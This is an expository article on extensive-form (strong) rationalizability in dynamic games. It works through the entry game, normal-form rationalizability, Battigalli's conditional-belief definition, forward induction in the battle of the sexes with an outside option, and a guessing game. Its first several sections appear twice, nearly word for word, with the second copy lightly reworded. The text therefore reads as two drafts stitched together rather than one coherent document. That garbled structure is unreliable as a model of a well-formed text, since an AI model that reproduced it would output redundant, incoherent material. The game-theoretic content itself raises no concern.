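# Extensive-form rationalizability in dynamic games and how it differs from normal-form rationalizability

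## Dynamic games and rationalizability in the normal form

Extensive-form rationalizability is a solution concept in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which the result of one person's choice depends on what others choose. A solution concept is a rule that selects, in any game, the strategies players might reasonably adopt. Extensive-form rationalizability applies to dynamic games, where players move at different times and see at least part of what has happened so far. It selects the strategies open to a player who is rational, believes that the others are rational, and keeps looking for a rational explanation of their moves even after a move that the player had thought impossible. Pearce (1984) introduced it in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*. Recent authors, including Battigalli (2026) in *Rationalizability in Multistage games*, call it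 strong rationalizability.

Pearce's paper also contains a simpler concept, normal-form rationalizability, for games in which everyone chooses once without seeing the others' choices. Bernheim (1984) arrived at it independently in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, which *Econometrica* printed back to back with Pearce's paper. Normal-form rationalizability works on a table of strategies and payoffs. Anyone can turn a dynamic game into such a table, so in a sense the concept covers dynamic games too, but it allows behaviour that looks absurd once you consider the order of moves. A market-entry game with three possible endings is enough to show this.

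### Trees, information sets and strategies

A game tree is a diagram of everything that can happen in a game. It starts at a single point, the root, and branches wherever someone has to choose, with one branch for each available action. Each end point, where play is over, has a payoff for each player, a number that measures how much that player likes the ending. Payoffs are scaled so that a player facing uncertainty prefers the option with the higher average payoff.

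In the entry game, a firm (the entrant) decides whether to enter a market that another firm (the incumbent) has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and either fights, say with a price war, or accommodates. Fighting gives each firm −1, and accommodating gives each firm 1.

The incumbent in this game knows its position in the tree when its turn comes, but players often do not. An information set consists of all the positions in the tree that a player cannot tell apart when it is their turn to act. The same actions must be available at every position in the set, since otherwise the player could use the available actions to tell some of the positions apart. A game has perfect information when every information set contains a single position, as in chess and the entry game.

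*Multistage Games* (Battigalli 2025) gives an example of a game without perfect information. Ann can stay out, in which case she and Bob get 2 each, or go in. If she goes in, they simultaneously choose between two venues, B and S. If they meet at B, Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1. If they meet at S, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3. If they choose different venues, both get 0. The usual game tree puts Ann's choice of venue before Bob's and joins the two resulting nodes into one information set for Bob, because he knows that she went in but not which venue she chose.

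The theory also assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. For example, Ann remembers at her second move that she made the first. This assumption lets us order each player's information sets from earlier to later, which makes it meaningful to say that a player revises a belief as the game goes on. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, considers only finite games with perfect recall and no chance moves, and the definitions here do the same.

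A strategy is a complete plan that names an action at each of a player's information sets, including those that are never reached. The incumbent's strategy must specify what it would do after entry even if entry never happens. Read literally, the definition also requires Ann's strategy to name a venue even if she plans to stay out, so she has four plans: out with B, out with S, in with B, and in with S. The two plans that begin with staying out lead to the same outcome whatever Bob does. By convention, plans that differ only at information sets they themselves rule out reaching count as one strategy, which leaves Ann with three. The incumbent's two strategies remain distinct because the entrant's choice, not the incumbent's own plan, determines whether the incumbent gets to move.

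Once every player has a strategy, the whole course of play follows. Start at the root, take the action that the relevant player's strategy names, and repeat until an end point. The sequence of moves is the path. Each combination of strategies produces exactly one path and so exactly one list of payoffs, and one can therefore write the game as a table with a row for each strategy of one player and a column for each strategy of the other. That table is the normal form. (With more than two players it needs more dimensions, but nothing else changes.) For the entry game it looks like this, with the entrant's payoff first:

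| | Fight if entry | Accommodate if entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The tree has three end points, but the table has four cells. The outcome in which the entrant stays out fills both cells of the top row, because the incumbent's plan has no effect if the incumbent never gets to move.

### Beliefs, best replies and dominance

A belief, in this theory, is a probability distribution over the opponents' strategies. The expected payoff of a strategy under a belief is the average of its payoffs weighted by those probabilities. If μ(t) is the probability that player *i* gives to the opponents playing the combination *t*, then strategy *s* has expected payoff

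Uᵢ(s, μ) = Σ μ(t) · Uᵢ(s, t), summed over all *t*,

and *s* is a best reply to μ if no other strategy of player *i* has a higher expected payoff under the same μ. An entrant who gives probability *p* to fighting expects −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p from going in and 0 from staying out. Going in is a best reply when *p* is at most one half, and staying out is a best reply when *p* is at least one half.

Dominance compares strategies without reference to any particular belief. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff against every combination of opponents' strategies. It weakly dominates the other if it never gives a lower payoff and gives a higher one against at least one combination. The dominating strategy may be mixed, meaning a lottery over ordinary ("pure") strategies with fixed probabilities. We need not assume that players actually randomize, because mixed strategies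 are used here to identify which pure strategies a rational player could use.

They serve that purpose because of a theorem that Dean (2017), in *Rationalizability*, credits to Pearce. It states that a strategy *s* is never a best reply, whatever the player believes, if and only if some pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates it. If a mixture gives a higher payoff than *s* against everything the opponents can do, it also has a higher expected payoff under any belief, so at least one pure strategy in the mixture must beat *s* under that belief. Proving the converse, that a strategy that is never a best reply is strictly dominated, takes a geometrical argument about separating sets of payoff vectors.

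With three or more players, the theorem holds only if a player may believe that opponents' choices are correlated. Suppose Carol faces two opponents, one choosing up or down and the other left or right. She can take a safe 3 or one of three bets, each of which pays 0 if it loses. One pays 8 on up-left, another pays 8 on down-right, and a combined bet pays 4 on either. If she believes up-left and down-right each have probability one half, all three bets have an expected payoff of 4, so the combined bet is a best reply. Now suppose she must treat the opponents' choices as independent. The combined bet can do as well as both single bets only if up-left and down-right are equally likely, and under independence each then has probability at most one quarter. The combined bet's expected payoff is then at most 2, less than the safe 3. It is therefore not a best reply to any independent belief, even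 though no strategy strictly dominates it.

Bernheim required a player's beliefs about different opponents' strategies to be independent, arguing that players who choose separately cannot affect one another. Later writers mostly drop this restriction. One argument for dropping it is that a belief describes what a player knows, and she may think two opponents share a habit without thinking that either influences the other. The restriction has no effect in two-player games, which include most of the games that matter for extensive-form rationalizability.

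### Normal-form rationalizability

Knowing that a player is rational rules out strategies that are never a best reply. Knowing that the player knows the opponents are rational rules out more, because some best replies are best replies only to beliefs that give weight to irrational play. Rationalizability repeats this reasoning without limit. Let Rᵢ(0) be the set of all strategies of player *i*. For each *n*, let Rᵢ(n + 1) contain the strategies of player *i* that are a best reply to some belief giving probability 1 to the opponents' strategies in their sets R(n). The sets can only shrink, and in a finite game they stop shrinking after finitely many rounds and never become empty. The strategies that remain are the rationalizable ones.

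A small table from Battigalli (2025), in *Iterated Dominance and Rationalizability*, shows the rounds at work (the row and column names are added here):

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 3 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 0 | 1, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 3, 4 |

Middle always pays the row player 1. An even lottery between Top and Bottom pays 2, 2 and 1.5 against the three columns, so Middle is never a best reply and is eliminated in round one, even though neither Top nor Bottom strictly dominates it, since each pays 0 against some column. Centre survives round one because it is the column player's best reply to Middle, where it pays 5. Once Middle is eliminated, Centre pays 1 against both Top and Bottom, while an even lottery between Left and Right pays 1.5 and 2, so Centre is eliminated in round two. The procedure then stops because Top is a best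 reply to Left, Left to Top, Bottom to Right, and Right to Bottom.

Top and Right are therefore both rationalizable, although together they give both players a payoff of zero. The row player expects Left and the column player expects Bottom, both with sound reasons, but both are wrong. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each player's strategy is a best reply to the strategies the others actually play. Bernheim objected to Nash equilibrium because players in a game played once have no way to reach correct expectations, and rationality alone requires only that their expectations be coherent. He acknowledged that rationalizability gives less precise predictions. In his model of firms that choose how much to produce, only the Nash outputs are rationalizable with two firms, but with three or more, every output from zero to the monopoly output is rationalizable.

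Pearce's theorem lets one compute rationalizable strategies without considering beliefs. If correlated beliefs are allowed, each round of the definition removes exactly the strategies that are strictly dominated in the remaining table, so rationalizability matches the repeated removal of strictly dominated strategies round by round. In a finite game, the result is the same whether one removes every dominated strategy in each round or only one at a time, in any order. Suppose somebody overlooks a dominated strategy *s* and deletes others instead. Deleting opponents' strategies leaves fewer cases in which the dominating strategy has to do better, so it still dominates *s*. The dominating strategy can itself be deleted only if something else strictly dominates it, and that replacement also dominates *s*. So *s* can still be removed later. Battigalli tries this on a production game between two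 firms with five output levels each, deleting the lowest first, then the highest first, then both together, and ends every time with each firm producing 2 units. The corresponding question about order has a less simple answer for trees, as *The order independence of iterated dominance in extensive games* (Chen and Micali, 2013) explains.

### The entry game and the empty threat

In the table of the entry game, staying out is a best reply for the entrant if it believes fighting is likely, and entering is a best reply if it believes fighting is unlikely, so both strategies survive round one. Let *q* be the probability the incumbent gives to entry. Fighting has expected payoff 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q, and accommodating has 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q. Accommodating is therefore better by 2q, except at *q* = 0, where the two plans have the same expected payoff. So "fight if entry" is a best reply for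 an incumbent who is certain that the entrant will stay out. Round one eliminates no strategies, so the procedure stops there and all four cells of the table are rationalizable.

In one of those cells, which is a Nash equilibrium, the entrant stays out for fear of a price war. But once entry has occurred, the incumbent gets −1 from a price war and 1 otherwise. No belief could make a price war the better choice, so the threat is empty. An entrant who recognized this would enter and get 1.

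Further rounds of reasoning about rationality do not rule out the incumbent's plan to fight as long as the analysis uses only the normal form. The entrant knows that the incumbent is rational, but a rational incumbent may plan to fight if it is certain that the entrant will stay out. The incumbent can be certain of this because it believes that the entrant expects a fight, and the entrant may expect a fight because it believes that the incumbent is certain of no entry. These beliefs support one another, and all of them are consistent with common knowledge of rationality as the normal form represents it.

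Fighting is weakly dominated, so even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the entrant will enter makes accommodating strictly better. One might therefore object that fighting is rationalizable only because the incumbent is allowed to be certain that the entrant will stay out. Bernheim was troubled that his definition allowed weakly dominated strategies, but he also held that there is nothing strictly irrational about playing one when a player really is certain. Pearce treated caution as a requirement to be added to rationality. I think it is correct to separate the two, and that the entry game provides a better objection to normal-form rationalizability than the one about doubt.

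## Dynamic games and rationalizability in the normal form

Extensive-form rationalizability is a solution concept in game theory, a rule that selects the strategies players might reasonably adopt. It applies to dynamic games, where players move at different times and see at least part of what has happened so far. It selects the strategies open to a player who is rational, believes that the others are rational, and keeps looking for a rational explanation of their moves even after a move that the player had thought impossible. Pearce (1984) introduced it in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*. Battigalli (2026), in *Rationalizability in Multistage games*, and other recent authors call it strong rationalizability.

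Pearce's paper also contains a simpler concept, normal-form rationalizability, for games in which everyone chooses once without seeing the others' choices. Bernheim (1984) arrived at it independently in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, published in the same issue of *Econometrica*. The concept works on a table of strategies and payoffs. One can also write a dynamic game as such a table and apply the concept to it, but it then allows behaviour that looks absurd once one considers the order of moves. A market-entry game with three possible endings shows this.

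### Trees, information sets and strategies

A game tree is a diagram of everything that can happen in a game. It starts at a single point, the root, and branches wherever someone has to choose, with one branch for each available action. Each point where play ends has a number for each player, called a payoff, which measures how much that player likes the ending. Payoffs are scaled so that a player facing uncertainty prefers the option with the higher average payoff.

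In the entry game, a firm (the entrant) decides whether to enter a market that another firm (the incumbent) has to itself. If the entrant stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent sees this and either fights, say with a price war, or accommodates. Fighting gives each firm −1, and accommodating gives each firm 1.

The incumbent in this game knows its position in the tree when its turn comes, but players often do not. An information set is a point at which a player must act, and it consists of all the positions the player cannot tell apart. The same actions must be available at every position in the set, since otherwise the player could tell the positions apart by their actions. A game has perfect information when every information set contains a single position, as in chess and the entry game.

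An example from Battigalli (2025), *Multistage Games*, has imperfect information. Ann can stay out, which gives her and Bob 2 each, or go in. If she goes in, they simultaneously choose between two venues, B and S. Ann gets 3 and Bob gets 1 if both choose B, Ann gets 1 and Bob gets 3 if both choose S, and both get 0 if they choose different venues. The usual game tree puts Ann's choice of venue before Bob's and joins the two resulting nodes into one information set for Bob, because he knows that she went in but not which venue she chose.

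The theory also assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or did. At her second move, Ann remembers making the first. This assumption lets us order each player's information sets from earlier to later, and without that order it would make little sense to talk of a player revising a belief as the game goes on. Battigalli (1997), in *On Rationalizability in Extensive Games*, works throughout with finite games that have perfect recall and no chance moves, and the definitions below assume the same.

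A strategy is a complete plan that names an action at each of a player's information sets, including those that are never reached. The incumbent's strategy has to specify a response to entry even if entry never happens. Ann's strategy has to name a venue even if she plans to stay out, so under this definition she has four strategies: out with B, out with S, in with B, and in with S. But the two that begin with staying out lead to the same outcome whatever Bob does. By convention, plans that differ only at information sets they themselves rule out count as one strategy, which leaves Ann with three. The incumbent's two strategies remain distinct because the entrant decides whether the incumbent gets to move.

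Once every player has a strategy, the whole course of play follows. Start at the root, take the action that the relevant player's strategy names, and repeat until an end point. The sequence of moves is the path. Each combination of strategies produces exactly one path and so exactly one list of payoffs, and one can therefore write the game as a table with a row for each strategy of one player and a column for each strategy of the other. That table is the normal form. (With more than two players it needs more dimensions, but nothing else changes.) For the entry game it looks like this, with the entrant's payoff first:

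| | Fight if entry | Accommodate if entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Out** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **In** | −1, −1 | 1, 1 |

The tree has three end points, but the table has four cells. Both cells in the top row represent the ending in which the entrant stays out, because the incumbent's plan makes no difference if it never moves.

### Beliefs, best replies and dominance

A belief, in this theory, is a probability distribution over the opponents' strategies. The expected payoff of a strategy under a belief is the average of its payoffs weighted by those probabilities. If μ(t) is the probability that player *i* gives to the opponents playing the combination *t*, then strategy *s* has expected payoff

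Uᵢ(s, μ) = Σ μ(t) · Uᵢ(s, t), summed over all *t*,

and *s* is a best reply to μ if no other strategy of player *i* has a higher expected payoff under the same μ. An entrant who gives probability *p* to fighting expects −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p from going in and 0 from staying out. Going in is a best reply when *p* is at most one half, and staying out is a best reply when *p* is at least one half.

Dominance compares strategies without reference to any particular belief. One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives a higher payoff against every combination of opponents' strategies. It weakly dominates the other if its payoff is never lower and sometimes higher. The dominating strategy may be mixed, meaning a lottery over ordinary ("pure") strategies with fixed probabilities. Mixtures serve here to identify which pure strategies a rational player could use, so we need not assume that players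 actually randomize.

They serve that purpose because of a theorem that Dean (2017), in *Rationalizability*, credits to Pearce: a strategy is not a best reply to any belief if and only if some pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates it. One direction is easy to prove. If a mixture gives a higher payoff than *s* against everything the opponents can do, it also gives a higher expected payoff under any belief, so at least one pure strategy in the mixture must beat *s* under that belief. The converse, that every strategy that is never a best reply is strictly dominated, requires a geometric argument about separating sets of payoff vectors.

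With three or more players, the theorem holds only if beliefs may be correlated, meaning that a player may think two opponents' choices go together. Suppose Carol has two opponents, one choosing up or down and the other left or right. She can take a safe 3, make a bet that pays 8 if up-left happens and 0 otherwise, place the same bet on down-right, or take a combined bet that pays 4 if either happens. If she thinks up-left and down-right each have probability one half, all three bets have an expected payoff of 4, so the combined bet is a best reply and no strategy strictly dominates it. But if she must treat the opponents' choices as independent, the combined bet is never a best reply. It does as well as both single bets only if up-left and down-right are equally likely, and under independence each then has a probability of at most one quarter. The combined bet's expected payoff is then at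 most 2, which is less than the safe 3.

Bernheim required independence, arguing that players who choose separately cannot affect one another. Dean's definition, like many later ones, drops this requirement. A reasonable reply to Bernheim is that a belief describes what Carol knows, and she may think that two people share a habit without thinking that either influences the other. The issue does not arise in two-player games, where each player has only one opponent.

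### Normal-form rationalizability

A rational player plays only strategies that are a best reply to some belief about the opponents' strategies. Knowing that the opponents are rational can eliminate more strategies, because some are best replies only to beliefs that give weight to irrational play. Rationalizability repeats this reasoning without limit, as if rationality were common knowledge, meaning that everyone is rational, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Let Rᵢ(0) be the set of all strategies of player *i*. For each *n*, let Rᵢ(n + 1) be the set of strategies of player *i* that are a best reply to some belief giving probability 1 to the opponents' strategies in their sets R(n). These sets never grow, and in a finite game they stop shrinking after finitely many rounds and never become empty. The strategies that remain are the rationalizable ones.

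A small example from Battigalli (2025), in *Iterated Dominance and Rationalizability*, shows the rounds at work:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 4, 3 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 0 | 1, 5 | 1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 3, 4 |

Middle always pays the row player 1. Neither Top nor Bottom strictly dominates it, since each pays 0 against some column. But an even lottery between Top and Bottom pays 2, 2 and 1.5 against the three columns, so Middle is never a best reply and is eliminated in round one. Centre survives that round because it is the column player's best reply to Middle, where it pays 5. Once Middle is gone, Centre pays 1 against both Top and Bottom, while an even lottery between Left and Right pays 1.5 and 2, so Centre is eliminated in round two. The procedure then stops because each remaining strategy is a best reply to another remaining strategy: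 Top to Left, Left to Top, Bottom to Right, and Right to Bottom.

Top and Right are therefore both rationalizable, although together they give both players a payoff of zero. The row player expects Left and the column player expects Bottom, and both are wrong despite having sound reasons. In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each strategy is a best reply to the strategies the others actually play. Bernheim objected that players have no way to reach correct expectations in a game played only once, and that rationality alone requires only that their expectations be consistent. He acknowledged that rationalizability gives less precise predictions. In his model of firms that choose how much to produce, two firms have only their Nash outputs as rationalizable choices, but with three or more firms every output from zero up to the monopoly output is rationalizable.

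By Pearce's theorem, if players may hold correlated beliefs, each round of the definition of rationalizability removes exactly the strategies that a pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates in the remaining game. One can therefore find the rationalizable strategies by repeatedly removing strictly dominated strategies, without considering beliefs.

In a finite game, the order in which strictly dominated strategies are deleted does not affect the result, nor does it matter whether one deletes all of them in each round or only one at a time. Suppose a dominated strategy *s* is left in place while others are deleted. If opponents' strategies are deleted, the strategy that dominates *s* still does better against all those that remain. The dominating strategy can itself be deleted only if something else strictly dominates it, and that replacement also strictly dominates *s*. So *s* can still be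 deleted later. Battigalli tries deleting the lowest output first, the highest first, and both together in a production game between two firms with five output levels each, and every time each firm ends up producing 2 units. The answer is more complicated for game trees, and Chen and Micali (2013) worked it out in *The order independence of iterated dominance in extensive games*.

### The entry game and the empty threat

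In the table of the entry game, both of the entrant's strategies survive round one of the procedure, because staying out is a best reply to a belief that fighting is likely and going in is a best reply to a belief that it is unlikely. If the incumbent gives probability *q* to entry, its expected payoff is 2(1 − q) − q = 2 − 3q from fighting and 2(1 − q) + q = 2 − q from accommodating. Accommodating is therefore better by 2q whenever *q* is above zero. At *q* = 0 the payoffs are equal, so "fight if entry" is a best reply for an incumbent who is certain that nobody will enter. Round one removes nothing, so no later round can either, and all four cells of the table are rationalizable.

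In one of those cells, the entrant stays out for fear of a price war, and this is a Nash equilibrium. But after entry, the incumbent chooses between −1 and 1, and no belief could make −1 the better choice. The threat of a price war is therefore not credible, and an entrant who thought through the incumbent's choice would enter and get a payoff of 1.

Even common knowledge of rationality does not rule out the incumbent's plan to fight, so long as rationality means choosing a best reply in the payoff table. Planning to fight is a best reply if the incumbent is certain that the entrant will stay out. The incumbent can be certain of this because it thinks the entrant expects a fight, and the entrant can expect a fight because it thinks the incumbent is certain of no entry.

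The problem may be the incumbent's certainty that the entrant will stay out. Accommodating weakly dominates fighting, and it becomes strictly better if the incumbent assigns even a one-in-a-thousand probability to entry. Bernheim found it troubling that his definition allowed weakly dominated strategies, but he also held that they are not strictly irrational when a player really is certain. Pearce likewise treated caution as an addition to rationality, to be made where it seems appropriate.

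That division seems right, but the entry game supports an objection that does not depend on doubt. Suppose instead that the incumbent writes "fight" or "accommodate" on a slip of paper and seals it in an envelope before the entrant moves. The entrant never sees the slip, and a referee carries out the instruction if entry occurs. This game has a different tree, since the incumbent commits itself without knowing whether anyone will enter, but its payoff table is identical. In the envelope game, an incumbent who is certain of no entry loses nothing by writing "fight", and an entrant who suspects this has good reason to stay out. Any concept that uses only the table must give both games the same answer. Some theorists, starting with von Neumann and Morgenstern, have held that the table is all one needs. Battigalli points out in his lecture on multistage games that this amounts to analysing the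 game as though each player secretly and irreversibly committed to a strategy at the outset. In the original entry game, no player makes such a commitment, and the incumbent chooses after seeing the entrant arrive.

Normal-form rationalizability gives each player one belief, held before play. To update it after entry, the incumbent would use Bayes' rule, dividing the prior probability of each entrant strategy that leads to entry by the total prior probability of entry. If the incumbent was certain of no entry, that total is zero and the rule is undefined. The incumbent then needs what *Rational Planning in Multistage Games* (Battigalli, 2026) calls a "brand new conjecture", which cannot be derived from the old belief. Normal-form rationalizability does not require one. It evaluates each strategy once, before play, when an incumbent certain of no entry gives the loss from fighting zero weight,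 so no number of iterations can rule out the threat to fight.

After entry, any new belief the incumbent forms must give entry probability 1, so fighting yields −1 and accommodating yields 1. Extensive-form rationalizability requires a strategy to be optimal under such a belief at every information set the strategy can reach. This removes fighting in round one and staying out in round two.

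## The definition of extensive-form rationalizability

In the entry game, asking what the incumbent believes once the entrant has entered was enough to rule out the empty threat. Larger games have many such points, so a general definition has to specify what each player believes at every information set, including those the player never expected to reach, and how these beliefs narrow as the players reason further about one another. Pearce gave such a definition in 1984. Battigalli thought it difficult to understand and tricky to handle, and in 1997 he published an equivalent version that works by restricting players' beliefs.

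### A belief for every information set

A conditional belief system gives a player one belief about the opponents' strategies for each of the player's information sets. The belief at an information set *h* may give positive probability only to combinations of these strategies that reach *h*. A combination *t* reaches *h* if the player has some strategy that, together with *t*, produces a path through *h*.

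Bayes' rule connects beliefs at different information sets. Write μ(t | h) for the probability that the player gives to *t* at *h*, and let S₋ᵢ(h) be the set of opponents' combinations that reach *h*. If *g* comes before *h*, and the belief at *g* gives S₋ᵢ(h) a probability above zero, then

μ(t | h) = μ(t | g) / μ(S₋ᵢ(h) | g) for every *t* in S₋ᵢ(h).

In the game where Ann either stays out or goes in and picks a venue, Bob might start by giving probability 0.5 to her staying out, 0.4 to her going in and choosing B, and 0.1 to her going in and choosing S. When he learns that she went in, he divides 0.4 and 0.1 by their sum, which gives 0.8 for B and 0.2 for S. If he had been certain that she would stay out, the rule would not apply, and he would need a new belief, like the surprised incumbent.

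Players who ignore Bayes' rule when it applies can end up with less than they could have had for certain. Battigalli, Catonini and Manili (2021), in *Belief change, Rationality, and Strategic Reasoning in Sequential Games*, give an example with two players, Isa and Joe. Isa can take 2 at once or continue. If she continues, she can take 1 or continue again, and then Joe chooses between an ending that pays her 4 and one that pays her 0. Isa learns nothing about Joe between her two moves, so her belief about his choice should not change. But if she gives the ending that pays 4 a probability above one half at her first move and below one quarter at her second, she continues at first because she expects more than 2, then stops because she expects less than 1. She gets 1 when she could have had 2.

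Battigalli (1997) words the definition slightly differently. Each player keeps a single conjecture from one information set to the next until play contradicts it, then adopts a new one that allows for what has happened. Conditioning the current conjecture on reaching *h* gives the belief μ(· | h), so the choice between the two wordings is a matter of convenience.

### Best replies along the way

A strategy *s* reaches *h* if the opponents have some combination of strategies that, together with *s*, leads play through *h*. The expected payoff of such a strategy at *h* is

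Uᵢ(s, μ | h) = Σ μ(t | h) · Uᵢ(s, t), summed over all *t* in S₋ᵢ(h),

and *s* is a best reply at *h* if no other strategy that reaches *h* has a higher expected payoff there. Extensive-form rationalizability requires a strategy to be a best reply at every information set that the strategy itself reaches. If Isa's strategy is to take 2 at once, it has to be optimal only at her first move, and what she would have done at her second move plays no part in the test. This fits the convention by which Ann's two plans to stay out count as one strategy.

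Some authors use a stricter test that requires a strategy to be optimal at every information set, even those the strategy prevents from being reached. The stricter test matters for describing what players plan, but not for predicting their moves. Battigalli and colleagues prove that every strategy that passes the weaker test produces the same moves as one that passes the stricter test under the same beliefs.

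### The rounds

Let Rᵢ(0) be the set of all strategies of player *i*, and let R₋ᵢ(k) be the set of combinations in which every opponent uses a strategy that survived round *k*. For each *n* from 1 upwards, a strategy *s* belongs to Rᵢ(n) if player *i* has a conditional belief system μ that meets two conditions:

- (a) At every information set *h* of player *i*, and for every *k* from 0 to *n* − 1, if some combination in R₋ᵢ(k) reaches *h*, then μ(· | h) gives probability 1 to R₋ᵢ(k).
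- (b) *s* is a best reply to μ(· | h) at every information set *h* that *s* reaches.

The extensive-form rationalizable strategies are those that belong to Rᵢ(n) for every *n*.

In round one, condition (a) does not restrict beliefs, because R₋ᵢ(0) contains all of the opponents' strategy combinations. Round one therefore removes only those strategies that no conditional belief system can justify. In later rounds, the requirement in condition (a) with the largest applicable *k* implies all the others, because the sets shrink from round to round. In round *n*, the belief at each information set *h* must therefore give probability 1 to the opponents' combinations that reach *h* and survived the most recent round, up to *n* − 1, that left any such combination.

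A hypothesis about the opponents is "consistent with play" at *h* if at least one combination of strategies that satisfies it reaches *h*. It does not matter whether the player expected to reach *h* or what probability the player gave the hypothesis earlier.

Battigalli describes the sequence R₋ᵢ(0), R₋ᵢ(1), R₋ᵢ(2), … as a hierarchy of increasingly strong hypotheses about the opponents. At each information set, a player holds the strongest hypothesis consistent with reaching that set and chooses accordingly. Battigalli and Siniscalchi later formalized this idea as a theory of reasoning in *Strong Belief and Forward Induction* (2002), and the "strong" in "strong rationalizability" echoes their term. Battigalli and colleagues prefer this name to "extensive-form rationalizability", which no longer identifies a single concept because there are several ways to extend rationalizability to game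 trees.

If all players move once and at the same time, each has a single information set, which every strategy reaches. Conditions (a) and (b) then reduce to the definition of normal-form rationalizability.

### The battle of the sexes with an outside option

Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg (2021), in *The implications of finite-order reasoning*, solve a game that resembles the one about the two venues but has different payoffs. Ann can stay out, which gives her 3, or go in. If she goes in, she chooses between U and D while Bob, who knows only that she went in, chooses between L and R. Ann's payoff comes first:

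| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

Bob's payoff when Ann stays out has no effect on the solution. Ann has three strategies (Out, In-U and In-D) and Bob has two (L and R).

In round one, Ann gets at most 2 from In-D and 3 from Out, so In-D is not a best reply at the start of the game under any belief. Let *p* be the probability she assigns to L. In-U has an expected payoff of 4p, so it is a best reply when *p* is at least 3/4, and Out is a best reply when *p* is at most 3/4. In-U must also be optimal after she has gone in. She learns nothing about Bob from her own move, so she still assigns probability *p* to L, and U is better than D when 4p > 2(1 − p), or *p* > 1/3. This holds whenever *p* is at least 3/4.

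Bob's choice depends on the probability *q* that he assigns to U once he sees that Ann has gone in. His expected payoff is 2*q* from L and 4(1 − *q*) from R, so L is a best reply when *q* is at least 2/3 and R when *q* is at most 2/3. Round one does not restrict *q*, so both of his strategies survive and the round removes only In-D.

At the start of round two, Ann's surviving strategies are Out and In-U, and only In-U reaches Bob's information set. Condition (a) therefore requires Bob to give In-U probability 1 there. L then gives him a payoff of 2 and R gives him 0, so R is eliminated. Ann keeps both of her strategies in this round, because both of Bob's strategies survived round one and she may still hold any belief about them.

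In round three, Ann must assign probability 1 to L. In-U then gives her 4 and Out gives her 3, so the procedure eliminates Out. Only In-U and L remain, and each is the best reply to the other, so the procedure stops. Ann gets 4 and Bob gets 2.

In round two, Bob reasons that Ann gave up a sure 3 by going in and can get more than 3 only if she chooses U and he chooses L. If she is rational, she must therefore be planning U. Game theorists call this forward induction, because Bob uses the move he has seen to draw a conclusion about Ann's simultaneous, unseen move. He does so even if he was certain at the start that she would stay out. In that case, his initial belief implies nothing about whether she would choose U or D after going in, so condition (a) alone determines what he concludes.

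The solution therefore depends on restricting the beliefs of surprised players. Battigalli calls a weaker concept initial rationalizability. It restricts only players' initial beliefs and lets a surprised player believe anything. Under it, Bob may be certain that Ann will stay out and then, on seeing her go in, become certain that she will choose D. R is a best reply to that belief, so it survives, as it does when one analyses the game as a table, and Ann can still justify staying out.

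Out and R also form a Nash equilibrium, because Ann does best to stay out if Bob plays R, and Bob's plan does not lower his payoff if she stays out. Pearce used the tree partly because its information often allows one to exclude Nash equilibria that seem unreasonable, and this equilibrium is a good candidate. It requires Bob to be willing to interpret Ann's entry as the start of a plan that could never give her as much as staying out.

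### Information sets that no surviving strategy reaches

In the outside-option game, one of Ann's surviving strategies always leads to Bob's information set. Often none does. Battigalli's paper contains a game of this sort, and the following version has the same structure. Cora can stop or write down X or Y. If she does not stop, Dan learns that she has written something and guesses which letter it is. He gets 1 if he is right and 0 if he is wrong. Cora's payoffs are:

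| | Dan guesses X | Dan guesses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Stop** | 2 | 2 |
| **Write X** | 1 | 3 |
| **Write Y** | 0 | 1 |

Round one removes writing Y, which always gives Cora a lower payoff than stopping. Writing X survives because it is a best reply if she thinks Dan will guess Y with probability at least one half. Round two removes guessing Y because Dan, if he has to guess, must believe that she wrote X. In round three, Cora expects him to guess X, so she stops for a payoff of 2 instead of writing X for a payoff of 1.

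In round four, Cora's only remaining strategy is to stop, which does not reach Dan's information set. Under the definition, his beliefs there must be based on the most recent round whose surviving strategies do reach it. This is round two, when Cora could still stop or write X. Dan must therefore continue to believe that she wrote X, so guessing Y remains eliminated. He no longer believes that Cora has reasoned as far as round three, since her move contradicts that, but he still believes that she would not write the letter that can only lose her money.

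The fallback to earlier rounds is essential. If the definition restricted Dan's belief only by the latest set of survivors, then in round four no survivor would reach his information set, so he could believe anything, and guessing Y would return. In round five, Cora could again hope for a guess of Y, and writing X would return. The sets would then be the same as after round one, and the procedure would cycle forever. Condition (a) prevents this by requiring Dan's belief to be consistent with the survivors of every earlier round where possible. De Vito (2025), in *Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle*, makes the same point about a related, more cautious concept, in which players never completely rule out any opposing strategy. If players had to believe only in the latest survivors, the sets would not necessarily shrink from one round to the next.

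The guessing game also shows why the restriction has to apply at information sets. A subgame is a part of the tree that starts at a single position and never splits an information set, so it can be analysed as a game in its own right. Cora's two letters lead to different positions that Dan cannot tell apart, so the only subgame is the whole game. A definition that restricted beliefs only at the start of each subgame would not restrict Dan's belief when he has to guess. Extensive-form rationalizability restricts his belief at his information set because he must act there.

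### How much the updating rule matters

Bayes' rule as stated above connects beliefs only at information sets that follow one another in the tree. Battigalli and colleagues compare it with two stricter rules. The first requires a player who has the same information about the opponents at two information sets to hold the same belief at both. The second, which is the strictest, requires players to revise their beliefs as if they could condition on any event about the opponents' strategies, even events that no information set corresponds to.

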